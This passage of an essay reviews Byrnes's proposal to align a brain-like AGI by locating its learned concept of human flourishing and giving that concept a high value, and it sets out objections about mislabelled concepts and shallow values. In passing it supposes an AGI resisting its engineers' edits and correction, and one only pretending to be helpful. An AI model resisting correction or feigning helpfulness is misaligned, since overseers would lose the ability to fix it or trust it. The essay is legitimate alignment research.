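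For an AGI, he suggests the concept of human flourishing. The AGI would first learn about the world, including from human language, until it had this concept. The engineers would then find the corresponding activity, perhaps by seeing what becomes active when somebody in a video says "human flourishing", and give it a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero.

That last step would probably make the AGI incompetent at first. Recharging its battery would have no value, so it would have to work out each time that a charged battery helps people flourish. A perfect planner could manage this, but Byrnes doubts a real one could. He suggests letting the old values fade gradually while credit assignment gives new value to useful steps. The AGI might then come to care about some of those steps for their own sake, since nothing in its code would distinguish means from ends.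 Byrnes hopes flourishing would keep a much higher value than anything that only contributes to it.

He calls this plan mediocre and says he can't tell whether it would lead to a good future, but he knows of no strong reason why it must fail. Nobody can say what an AGI would do if it cared above all about human flourishing, and no human has motives like that to compare it with. The timing is difficult too, because the engineers would have to act after the AGI had learned the concept but before it was able and willing to resist them.

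A more basic difficulty is that concepts in a learned world model have no labels. The activity that appears when somebody says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes accepts this objection and suggests checking when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to. Decoding the latent could also help, because if it produces someone talking to a camera, the engineers have probably found the wrong one. But an abstract concept may not decode into a clear picture, so they would also need counterfactual tests. For example, the edited critic should give a higher value to people who are doing well but never say so than to people who only say they are.

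Some concepts would be even harder to find. An engineer might prefer the AGI to value being helpful and open to correction. To identify that concept in the AGI's view of itself, she would have to catch it being sincerely helpful, but it might behave exactly the same way if it were only pretending. Byrnes gives this as one reason for choosing flourishing, which an AGI can observe in other people.

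Even the right concept could produce shallow values. In Byrnes's simplest model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose flourishing has a value of 9 and everything else has a value of 0. The thought "curing this disease will help people flourish" might have three equally weighted parts and so a value of 3. But "printing posters about human flourishing" could also have three equally weighted parts and a value of 3, just as the moon lover's cards are appealing because they show the moon. The two thoughts could have different values, since the weights depend on how the agent is thinking, but the edit itself doesn't ensure that they do.

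Byrnes answers a cruder version of this worry, that the AGI would deceive itself. A person who loves the moon wouldn't convince herself that a paper circle on her ceiling is the moon, because she would judge that plan by her present values, and it does nothing for the real moon. Plans to destroy something valuable should also look bad. If a thought begins with people flourishing and ends with nobody flourishing, the value falls from 9 to 0, which resembles a large negative temporal-difference error. Byrnes says he is still unsure of the details.

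One reader replied that people fool themselves like this all the time. Someone who can't tell a genuine smile from a forced one may try to make people happy but only make them smile. People who value peace and harmony sometimes avoid every argument, which makes conflicts harder to resolve. They may also resist correction, because they judge the better goal by their existing values, which the shallow version already satisfies. The reader thought it would be better to help an AI's values mature than to fix them in place.

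Byrnes agreed that an AGI could fail in ways like these, but he was more worried about what it would do before its values matured, since later regret wouldn't help if it had already wiped out humanity. The reader's objection still seems strong against a single edit. An AGI's concept of flourishing would keep changing as it learned, and the things the concept groups together might no longer occur together in situations no human has faced. The engineers could repeat their tests as it learned, but they would have to think of the right situations to test.

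Byrnes has spent most of his research time on a different approach, which is to work out how human social instincts operate and give an AGI a reward function inspired by them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* continues that work and assumes that attempts to pause AI development have failed. According to a summary posted with *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the revised series also makes reward function design a research priority. With this approach, the evaluator would learn its values gradually from reward, and engineers wouldn't have to find the right concept before training, but they would still have to find out which concepts had ended up with high values.
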